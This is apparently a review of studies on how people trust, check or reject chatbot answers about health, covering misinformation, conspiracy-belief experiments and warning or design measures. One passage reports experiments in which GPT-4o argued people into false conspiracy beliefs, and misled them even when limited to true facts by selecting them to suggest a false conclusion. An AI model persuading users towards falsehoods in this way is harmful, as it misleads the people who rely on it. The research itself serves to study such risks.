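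The chatbot was very accurate on these items because the researchers had removed the six it got wrong. Discussing an item with it raised participants' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session.

Nearly all of this decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 26 points, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants had therefore become worse at telling real from fake, not just more trusting or more suspicious of everything.

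The study measured a decline, not just a failure to improve, but it cannot show that the chatbot caused it, because no comparison group judged the same items for four weeks without AI. The fake items in the last session may have been harder to recognise. Participants may also have lost interest by their third 40-minute session, and carelessly answering "real" to most items would produce the same pattern. Each person judged only about four new items per session, so a drop of 15 percentage points amounts to 0.6 of an item.

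If participants had suffered a lasting loss of skill, they should also have made worse judgements at the start of the later sessions, before they talked to the chatbot. The published tests of change over time use only the judgements they made after talking to it, when they may have been tired or still expecting help.

Rani and colleagues' evidence better supports the conclusion in their paper's full title, that the conversations built no lasting discernment skills, than their stronger conclusion that AI ultimately degrades people's ability to detect misinformation. Even the weaker conclusion is uncertain, since harder items in the later sessions could have hidden a small gain.

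Participants often thought they had learned something. Eighteen of the 67 began sceptical and later credited the chatbot with teaching them, for example by showing them how to compare sources. Others noticed that it had checked the stories for them, and one described being "fairly passive" while it did so.

When the chatbot asked guiding questions, participants tended to be less accurate during the conversation but more accurate on later fake items. These correlations come from a small number of conversations, but they fit the idea that people learn more when they have to do some of the reasoning themselves.

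There is some evidence of the same problem among professionals. Rani and colleagues cite an observational study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer unaided after using an AI tool for the task. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom never had a practised skill to lose, so the more likely harm for them is that they don't develop one.

Studies of habitual AI users have had mixed results. Ahmed and colleagues found that people who depended more on AI distinguished less between accurate and inaccurate medical text, but in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment, people who used language models more often did not find ChatGPT's false texts any more credible. The first study measured dependence and the second measured frequency of use, and neither followed people over time.

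### When chatbots correct misconceptions

People also bring false beliefs to chatbots, and an accurate chatbot can correct them. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 149 US students to use ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change, including common myths. The students' average score for misconceptions about the flu vaccine fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, and their attitudes towards vaccination became more favourable.

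Misconceptions about climate change stayed at 2.20. They were lower than those about vaccines to begin with, so there was less to correct. ChatGPT also acknowledged people's experiences or concerns in about half of the vaccine conversations but only 6% of those about climate change. It encouraged users to check information in 59% of the vaccine conversations and 9% of the climate change ones. These differences may have contributed to the results, but the study did not test this.

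Lu and colleagues had no comparison group, so some students may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because climate misconceptions did not change. Telling students that ChatGPT was highly credible, or not very credible, did not change the results, which suggests that the content of ChatGPT's answers mattered more than its reputation.

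Trials with people who believed conspiracy theories provide stronger evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with an AI substantially and durably reduced such beliefs. Only about 8% of the theories in that trial concerned health, according to Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026). The most common subject was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, in which few people now have a personal stake.

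For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Their 554 participants each described a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed, then had three rounds of conversation with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist. A control group talked to the AI about the fire department.

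| Conversation | Average change in belief, in points out of 100 | Share who stopped believing the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About the theory, with an AI | −7 | 12% |
| About the theory, with an apparent human | −13 | 18% |
| About the fire department, with an AI | +1 | Under 1% |

A 7-point reduction is modest, but the participants already distrusted the vaccine and the conversation was short. The control group makes it unlikely that they would have changed their minds without it.

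The same model, following the same instructions, was nearly twice as persuasive when people thought it was human. Participants saw the apparent human as more neutral, which may explain part of the difference. If distrust of AI made people reject accurate corrections, it left their false beliefs in place. However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The remaining participants who thought they were talking to a human may have been easier to persuade, which would exaggerate the difference.

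An earlier experiment found no such difference. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and the rest that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5, regardless of what people had been told. Giving GPT-4o a more human-like tone also made no difference.

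Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their health, and that attitudes towards AI may have become more cautious. Alternatively, the word "expert" may have been too vague. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, only 45% of the people who had supposedly talked to an expert later described their partner in clearly human terms.

In both experiments, the chatbot changed people's minds about a claim they had brought to it, but neither experiment tested whether participants became better at judging other claims. The results are therefore compatible with those of Rani and colleagues, whose chatbot also corrected judgements of specific claims without any sign that the improvement carried over to others.

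### Trust moves people in both directions

A chatbot that can argue people out of a false belief might also be able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false.

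In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safety restrictions raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not significant, so the fact that one side was usually false gave people little protection. They rated the arguments in favour as slightly stronger and more informative than those against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

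These experiments offer the most direct evidence on whether trust itself makes false claims harder to spot. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust. Trust therefore seems to have made people more willing to believe the chatbot in general, rather than specifically worse at recognising its falsehoods. The most trusting users would end up better informed than others if the chatbot were accurate, and worse informed if it were misleading. Frequent AI users moved less in both directions.

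Costello and colleagues measured participants' trust but did not vary it, so some other trait of trusting people may explain the difference. The chatbots were also deliberately trying to persuade, whereas most chatbot errors about health are accidental. An accidental error may come with fewer supporting arguments, but it may be about something the user has no view on, such as a drug dose.

The false beliefs were fairly easy to correct. In the first experiment, participants who had heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation, in which the AI rebutted the false claims from the first. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, however, people can correct a false claim only after someone notices it.

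When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, partly by selecting true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. A health answer can mislead in the same way. For example, it could correctly list a vaccine's side effects but leave out how rare they are, and a user who checked each sentence would find no errors.

### Correct answers that users do not get

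People can also end up with the wrong answer when the chatbot can give the right one. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 members of the public, language models working alone identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

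A participant who gave the model the full scenario and copied its answer would have been right about 95% of the time, so too much trust in the models' answers cannot easily explain a gap of 60 points. Most of the loss must have occurred because the model did not receive the information it needed, it answered differently in conversation, or participants did not use the correct answers they got.

The two overall figures are not enough to determine how much each of these contributed. In the invented examples below, the results are almost the same, but for opposite reasons.

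| | Chatbot names the right condition | Users adopt it when it does | Users right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly lost information | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Mostly unused advice | 85% | 40% | 34% |

In the upper row, the chatbot gives many wrong answers because users have left out information. Users who accept these answers are overrelying, but they would not learn the right condition just by being more sceptical. In the lower row, the main problem is underreliance, and a warning to trust the chatbot less could make that problem worse.

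Both problems seem to occur. A patient may describe a symptom vaguely, play it down or leave out the detail that matters most. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that tests of medical chatbots usually miss this problem because they use cases that somebody has already described clearly. There is also evidence of unused advice, since the physicians in the 2024 trial and the students who used ChatGPT for quizzes both gained less from a language model than they could have.

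Errors are especially hard for users to spot when the chatbot is missing relevant information. For example, someone with a severe headache might not mention that it came on within seconds, and the chatbot might suggest a tension headache. That answer may be reasonable for the symptoms described, and a reliable page about tension headaches would seem to confirm it. To catch the error, the user would have to know that the speed of onset matters, or the chatbot would have to ask about it.

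## Who checks a chatbot's answer and who accepts it

Some people check nearly everything a chatbot tells them and others check nothing, so an average rate of reliance may describe few users. The most detailed evidence on these differences comes from *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

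The questions covered obscure facts, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could ask it follow-up questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others got the same answers from a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

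### Checking as a habit

Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages (anything other than a chatbot or an AI summary) for all six questions, 63 opened none, and only 54 opened them for some questions but not others. Yet when the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. Many people seem to think they check selectively when they mostly follow a habit.

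Participants were no more likely to open ordinary pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more in general opened these pages less often and sent the chatbot more follow-up messages. A follow-up question can expose a mistake, but the reply comes from the same source as the original answer.

Hardly anyone checked answers by following the chatbot's source links, which accounted for about 1% of the ordinary pages people opened. Most people who wanted to check evidently preferred to search themselves. Kim and colleagues gave participants links and told them not to search the web, so their experiment may overstate how much people use links at home.

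People are probably more flexible about when they check an answer in daily life than these figures suggest. All six questions were difficult, and little depended on any of them. Someone who checked none of the answers might still check the dose of a child's medicine.

### When trust helps and when it hurts

The table shows how several traits and behaviours related to choosing the correct answer. A positive number means people with more of the trait or behaviour were correct more often. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

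| | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in chatbots in general | 0.54* | −0.37* |
| Familiarity with the topic | 0.35* | −0.45* |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | −1.55* | 0.91* |
| Chatbot literacy | −0.15 | 0.41* |
| Other AI pages opened | 0.53* | 0.11 |
| Ordinary web pages opened | −0.14 | 0.08 |

These coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds for each standard deviation of the trait. A coefficient of 0.54 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7. If someone had a 70% chance of being correct when the chatbot was right, one standard deviation more trust would raise that chance to 80%. If they had a 30% chance when the chatbot was wrong, the same increase would lower it to 23%. Over all the questions, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

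The researchers measured trust after the task, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Participants who caught the chatbot's errors may have reported less trust because of those errors. This is less likely because the trust questions were about chatbots in general, but it is still possible.

Familiarity with a topic also made people more likely to accept the chatbot's errors. Participants rated their familiarity at only about 2 out of 7 on average, so even those who rated themselves more familiar probably knew only a little. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. One question asked which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot sometimes said Asian elephants, the subject of a later and more famous study. Someone who vaguely remembered the elephant study would have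 felt that the chatbot was confirming what they knew. Common health misconceptions could mislead people in the same way.

Chatbot literacy was the only trait in the table that helped participants when the chatbot was wrong without detectably hurting them when it was right. Participants rated how well they understood seven terms, including "hallucination" and "large language model". Those with higher scores did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they read.

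### The effect of a warm chatbot

The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer (coefficient 0.72). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot's error would have a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one's, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%.

*The Decision to Verify* emphasises that a warm style significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers. But the coefficient for right answers was almost as large (0.66) and narrowly missed significance, so warmth probably made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. It had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers.

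Participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm one. A comparison with an impersonal chatbot might have shown a larger effect.

### Whether checking made people more accurate

People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This is weak evidence against checking, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. Even a relevant Wikipedia page supported the chatbot's wrong answer about plant species. People may also have opened more pages when they were struggling. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where most of the pages were accurate, people who opened them did better.

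Participants who opened more pages from other AI tools were more accurate when the chatbot was right. *The Decision to Verify* suggests using a second AI to reduce misplaced reliance, but a further analysis gives reason to doubt that this would help. People who generally used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, yet they were no more accurate on the questions for which they used those tools more than usual. The difference in accuracy may therefore be due to who uses these tools rather than to the second AI's answers.

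In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, patients and relatives described checking answers as routine, and one used "two or more AI tools as cross reference". This check can fail, because two chatbots that find the same misleading page may give the same wrong answer.

The experiment is also limited because none of its questions were about health. Most people who started the survey left after learning that they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

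### What people say they do with health answers

Most of the evidence on health questions is self-reported. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers from several countries in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information in the past year, 12 said they had cross-checked the information and 30 said they had followed it.

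| Source of health information | Users | Cross-checked it | Followed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search engines | 291 | 49% | 63% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31% | 65% |
| Social media | 119 | 36% | 50% |
| Health forums | 84 | 23% | 58% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19% | 48% |

At least 18 people followed a chatbot's information without cross-checking it, even if everyone who cross-checked it also followed it. Yun and Bickmore describe people as more cautious with chatbots than with other sources. That description fits the lower rate of following chatbots' information but not the lower rate of cross-checking it.

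People may have used search engines more often than chatbots, giving them more chances to check something at least once during the year. A search engine also shows several sources, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer. With only 63 chatbot users, the true share who cross-check could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%, and habits may have changed since 2024.

A single coherent answer may make checking seem unnecessary. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) watched 22 people solve health tasks with web search and an AI chat side by side. *The Decision to Verify* reports that the participants who mainly used the chat were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and that some considered the chat more reliable because its answers "sounded reasonable".

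*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that people mostly used AI alongside web search, not in place of it. They often began with a chatbot and moved to other sources when they wanted stronger evidence. They checked answers only some of the time, and more often when they thought the stakes were high. However, only six of the studies examined checking, and 19 measured whether people intended or were willing to use AI.

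It is sensible to check a chatbot's answer when the stakes seem high, but the chatbot can influence how high they seem. In the Saudi survey reported in *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% of participants said they had postponed seeing a doctor because AI had reassured them, and 25.3% said they had sought care because AI recommended it. The survey does not show how often either decision was right.

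### Health literacy and age

Alhur and Alnasser (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Determinants of Following and Verifying AI-Generated Health Advice*, surveyed 487 Saudi adults who had used AI for health. Those with better e-health literacy, the ability to find, judge and use health information online, had stronger intentions to check the advice (a standardised coefficient of 0.36, where 0 would mean no association). Those who found the information mentally demanding had weaker intentions to check and stronger intentions to follow the advice unchecked. If people act as they intend to, they may be least likely to check the answers they find hardest to understand.

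The participants were mostly men and relatively well educated, and the survey did not record what they actually did. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, which asked about past behaviour, the link between literacy and checking was much weaker (correlation 0.12). People with higher literacy scores were also slightly more likely to follow the information they found.

Both surveys asked people to rate their own skills, so a high score may partly reflect confidence. KFF suggests that users' confidence in their own judgement may be why few confirm what they read with a doctor or another source. Self-ratings also do not show whether people can apply information. Some of Degachi and colleagues' participants read a correct page and still drew the wrong conclusion.

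The evidence on age is mixed. *What Drives Users' Intention to Discern AI-Generated Health Misinformation?* (Gu, Zhuo and Jiang, 2026) reports an experiment with 594 people in which older users were less inclined to scrutinise AI health information, as were people who thought AI was good at diagnosis. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, older people checked online health information slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance. Younger people were more likely to use chatbots for health, so a young user who checks as often as an older one may still accept more errors in total.

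### Doctors as a check on chatbots, and the reverse

People who have trouble getting care have particular reason to use a chatbot. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults had used AI for health information, according to the policy group Texas 2036. KFF also found higher use among Black and Hispanic adults. But adults with higher incomes and more education also turn to AI more often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

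These figures show who asks chatbots, not who accepts the answers unchecked. But poor access to care removes one way of catching an error. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment.

People who do see a doctor may not mention the chatbot, so the doctor may not think to correct what they have read. In the Saudi survey on the effects of AI use, 66.3% of those who answered a question about their doctor's opinion had not told a health professional that they used AI.

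There is little evidence that distrust of doctors drives people to chatbots. Yun and Bickmore found no significant link between people's trust in their health care team and whether they used chatbots, checked information or followed it. Texas 2036 notes that 80% of adults in KFF's March poll had sought health information from a health professional in the past year. Neither result rules out a smaller group who prefer chatbots because they distrust doctors.

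Some people use chatbots to check what doctors tell them. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, describes people who asked an AI to compare or interpret information from clinicians. Saudi adults with diabetes or high blood pressure used chatbots to confirm health information, according to *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, but had more confidence in a doctor's judgement of what care they needed. Checking with a chatbot could catch a doctor's mistake, but a wrong answer could also lead a patient to reject correct advice.

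Most of this evidence comes from a few countries. Of the 27 studies in Alon and Levkovich's review, eight were from the United States and three each from Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and China. Only one was from Nigeria, and the review found little from South Asia or Latin America. Someone with no clinic nearby may have no doctor to consult and no good web page in the local language, so findings from richer countries about who checks a chatbot's answers may not apply to them.

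### People who reject correct answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, 31 participants said they distrusted chatbots by default, and 19 said they trusted them. One of the distrustful participants wrote that chatbots "were mostly wrong", although the one in the study had answered correctly half the time.

Low trust can look like good judgement because distrustful people accept fewer of the chatbot's errors. The table applies the experiment's trust coefficients to the earlier example of someone who is correct 70% of the time when the chatbot is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. "Lower trust" means trust that is one standard deviation lower.

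| | Average trust | Lower trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the chatbot is right | 70% | 58% |
| Correct when the chatbot is wrong | 30% | 38% |
| Correct overall, if the chatbot is right half the time | 50% | 48% |
| Correct overall, if the chatbot is right 90% of the time | 66% | 56% |

If trust caused these differences, this person would lose 2 percentage points by trusting the experiment's unreliable chatbot less, and 10 points by trusting a better one less.

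Someone who checks every answer and then accepts the right ones has not underrelied, though *The Decision to Verify* treats checking every answer as a possible sign of underreliance. Checking everything was reasonable with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The problem arises when people assume that whatever they find elsewhere must be better than the chatbot's answer.

People can also underrate a chatbot on particular questions. Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its right answers. If someone had an 80% chance of choosing the right answer, a rise of one standard deviation in this belief would lower that chance to about 46%. Participants rated the difficulty afterwards, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer. But those who rated more questions as hard for the chatbot did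 slightly worse overall, even though half of its answers were wrong.

Other people have outdated experience of chatbots, or reject advice that conflicts with their beliefs. People also fail to use some correct advice for reasons that have little to do with trust. This may have happened in Bean and colleagues' study when people failed to recognise the right condition.

Distrust is only one reason people avoid chatbots altogether. Of the 74 people in Yun and Bickmore's survey who had not used ChatGPT for any purpose in the past year, 34 saw no need for it, 11 did not trust AI and three had found its answers unsatisfactory. Their non-use is not underreliance, because they were not rejecting a particular answer, though some may have missed useful information.

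The consequences of underreliance depend on what people do instead. Someone who rejects a chatbot's correct advice about a drug interaction loses a few minutes if they call a pharmacist, but may take both drugs if they have nobody to call.

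## Which warnings and design changes reduce misplaced reliance

Researchers judging a warning or design change have to measure how it affects reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. Only some of the tests below measured both, and none involved people deciding what to do about their own symptoms.

| Measure | What it should change | What researchers tested it on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General disclaimer | Trust in the chatbot | Correct information about sunscreen |
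| Detailed risk messages | Trust in the chatbot | Ratings of trust in AI for health |
| Expressed doubt | Trust in a particular answer | Right and wrong answers to medical questions |
| Highlighted passages | Which claims users check | Computer code, web search and hospital instructions |
| Plainer style | Trust in the chatbot | Right and wrong advice to health workers |
| Forced effort | Whether users think before accepting | Right and wrong advice about meals |
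| Training | Resistance to false claims | False essays, mostly about health |

Source links and the check button in Liao and Sundar's experiment help users test an answer after they have read it.

### Disclaimers and risk messages

In January 2026, ChatGPT's standard disclaimer read: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The same disclaimer appears whether someone asks about a recipe or an overdose, so it cannot help users tell right answers from wrong ones and can at most make them warier of every answer.

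In October 2023, researchers tested a more pointed disclaimer on 508 German adults. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation about it with a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Half were first told that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor.

The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Participants' existing attitudes towards chatbots were much more strongly related to their trustworthiness ratings (effect size 0.55, against 0.07 for the disclaimer).

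More than half of the participants failed a check of whether they had taken in the information they were given. But the result was similar when the researchers excluded them, so inattention cannot fully explain it. The researchers suspected that the disclaimer was too general.

The experiment is good evidence that a general disclaimer has little effect on trust. But all the information in the conversation was correct, so the experiment could not test whether a disclaimer helps people reject errors. If the disclaimer had made the information seem less credible, that would have been a step towards underreliance.

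More detailed warnings lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-line disclaimer with a series of cards in an experiment with 500 US adults. Each card named a risk, explained it and showed a health conversation with an inappropriate chatbot reply. For each card, participants had to say how important the risk was and whether they had known about it. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with answers from GPT-5.2 and rated their trust in AI for health information.

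Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen cards warning of risks and 3.13 among those who had not. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models produce errors made no clear difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without). One participant concluded simply that AI "can not be trusted". Many wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how.

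Among people who saw only the one-line disclaimer, trust was highest in those who least understood language models. The cards lowered this group's trust the most, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a correction of excessive trust. That is plausible, but they scored understanding from just two questions and did not measure how much trust the answers deserved. Participants had also just read several examples of failure, so some of the effect may fade within days.

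The larger gap in the evidence is that participants never had to accept or reject an answer. It is therefore unclear whether lower trust would have led them to accept fewer errors, reject more correct advice, or behave no differently.

The cards also seem hard to use in a chatbot. Participants had to respond to each card before moving on, whereas people seem to ignore a familiar line of small print. A company could show the cards once, when someone opens an account, but users would probably learn to click through them if they appeared before every health question.

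Bickmore and colleagues (2021) advised designers of conversational assistants to warn users and also show them how the system had interpreted their medical question. Showing the interpretation could expose errors that a disclaimer cannot. For example, someone who sees that the chatbot has taken "a sudden, terrible headache" to mean "a headache" can correct it before reading the answer.

### Expressing doubt about an answer

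Unlike a disclaimer, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" can apply to only some answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative test of such phrases on medical questions, though its AI answers came from a version of Microsoft's Copilot that is now more than three years old. Some of the same researchers later ran the source-link experiment with the fictional AI Theta.

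The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Most saw an AI's answer to each question, with links, and four of the eight answers were correct. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Another group had no AI, and everyone could search the web.

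The table shows how often each group was correct. The last column projects what would happen if the AI were right nine times out of ten and people behaved the same way.

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall | If the AI were right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% | 83% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% | 86% |
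| AI with "It's not clear" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% | 84% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

The first-person phrase raised overall accuracy by about nine points. Nearly all the gain came from questions the AI had answered wrongly, but Kim and colleagues split the results this way only in an exploratory analysis. The impersonal phrase had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

People with no AI did best, because they used their own web searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% among people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. They also finished faster. But this result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If it had been right nine times out of ten, the group without it would probably have come last.

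The phrases carried no information about which answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues attached them at random. Their effect on a right answer can therefore be compared with their effect on a wrong one. In the group that saw the impersonal phrase, people were correct 15.2 points more often when it appeared on a wrong answer, and 11.7 points less often when it appeared on a right one. An expression of doubt does more good than harm when

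share of doubted answers that are wrong × gain > share that are right × loss.

For the gain from the impersonal phrase to outweigh the loss, at least 43% of the doubted answers would have to be wrong. For the first-person phrase, which gained 8.4 points and lost three or four, the threshold is about 30%. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would therefore have to express doubt mainly about answers that are three or four times as likely to be wrong as its answers in general. These thresholds are rough, and they would be lower if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

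The first-person phrase looks more effective in the table's comparison between groups because people who saw it on some answers also did better on the answers without it. The phrase may have made them more careful throughout, or the groups may have differed by chance.

Expressing doubt about some answers can also make the others seem more certain. When the AI was right and expressed no doubt, people who had seen the impersonal phrase with other answers were correct 94.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% of people who never saw it. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." That assumption is dangerous unless the chatbot's doubts match its errors.

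The exact wording matters a good deal. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a trivia-question experiment from the same year, measured how often people relied on answers with different opening words.

| Opening phrase | Share of the time people relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
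| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These figures from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) are all multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 judgements, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the overall pattern is clear. An assertive opening raised reliance much higher than a plain one did, and an expression of doubt almost eliminated it.

Expressing doubt had a much weaker effect on the medical questions, where people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure". Those answers also gave an explanation and links, which may have outweighed the opening phrase. Chatbots usually explain their health answers too, so the smaller effect is probably closer to how their users would respond. If the larger effect applied, putting "I'm not sure" before correct advice to call an ambulance could stop people from calling one.

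Both experiments studied readers' reactions, which may be different now that people have used chatbots for years. Whether expressed doubt would help readers also depends on the chatbot expressing it about the right answers. Models' internal probabilities can help identify doubtful answers, but some leading models still guess on many questions they cannot answer.

### Highlighting doubtful passages and using a plainer style

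A chatbot could also mark the claims most likely to be wrong, so that users know where to check. Kim and colleagues describe promising results from earlier studies that highlighted uncertain parts of a model's output in computer code and web search. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which highlighting uncertain expressions reduced overreliance, but note that the effects of such measures vary between tasks and users.

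The evidence from health text is weaker. Ahmed and colleagues bolded errors in a hospital's discharge instructions, and average trust did not detectably change. However, bold type does not mark a passage as doubtful, and many people would take it as a sign of importance. A label such as "not confirmed by the linked page" might work better, but it would have the same side effect as expressed doubt if readers assumed that everything unlabeled was correct.

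The most encouraging result for a plainer style comes from the community health workers in Rajasthan, who relied less on wrong advice when it was given in the health department's formal voice. But they had official protocols to compare the advice with, and most patients do not.

Other evidence is less consistent. In *The Decision to Verify*, a warm chatbot probably made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. In another experiment, 380 people used an AI assistant that argued against experts' recommendations. Neither its warmth nor how much it tailored its arguments to each user changed how much people relied on it.

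Wadhwa and colleagues propose varying a chatbot's style with the risk, but none of these experiments tested this on members of the public. Such a chatbot could be friendly about sleep and formal about drug doses. The change of tone might alert users that a question is serious, or it might make frightened people feel dismissed.

### Making people think before they accept

Medical educators have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to make doctors reconsider before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice in an experiment that predates ChatGPT.

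The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice at once. Others had to do one of three things:

- make their own choice before they saw the advice
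- wait 30 seconds for the advice to appear
- click a button if they wanted to see it

The table shows the results for choosing the ingredient to remove. It combines the three kinds of forced effort, because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them.

| | Advice shown at once | Forced effort | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
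| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Requiring people to make an effort cut overreliance by a quarter but did not make them more accurate overall. They caught more of the AI's errors but seem to have made less use of its good advice. The published averages imply that, if the AI was right three quarters of the time, people who saw its advice at once were correct in about 72% of the cases where it was right, compared with 67% for people who had to make an effort.

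That five-point loss is an estimate from rounded figures and could be due to chance. If it is real, forced effort pays only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five:

19 × share wrong > 5 × share right

Participants rated the system as more complex when it forced them to make an effort (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was significant. The evidence that people disliked what helped them comes mainly from correlations, which showed that those who trusted and liked a version more did worse when its AI was wrong.

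People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more on the whole task. When the AI was wrong, they improved from 2% to 11% correct, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the simpler step of finding the right ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts. Forced effort may therefore help most people notice that something is wrong, but fewer of them then find the right answer.

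Deciding first is also difficult for someone who doesn't know what is causing a rash. A chatbot could instead ask what the person already suspects, but that would make it more likely to agree with them. A short wait doesn't require a prior opinion, though people who know nothing about the subject will have little to think about during it.

### Training people to resist false claims

The measures described so far depend on the chatbot's design, but training could in principle protect people whichever chatbot they use. People who experienced an automated aid's failures learned to watch only for failures of that kind, so training that covers more kinds of failure might work better.

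*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a training chatbot called Forty, which presents misconceptions and leads the user to argue against them. Forty draws on inoculation theory, the idea that people who practise refuting a weak argument become better at resisting a strong one.

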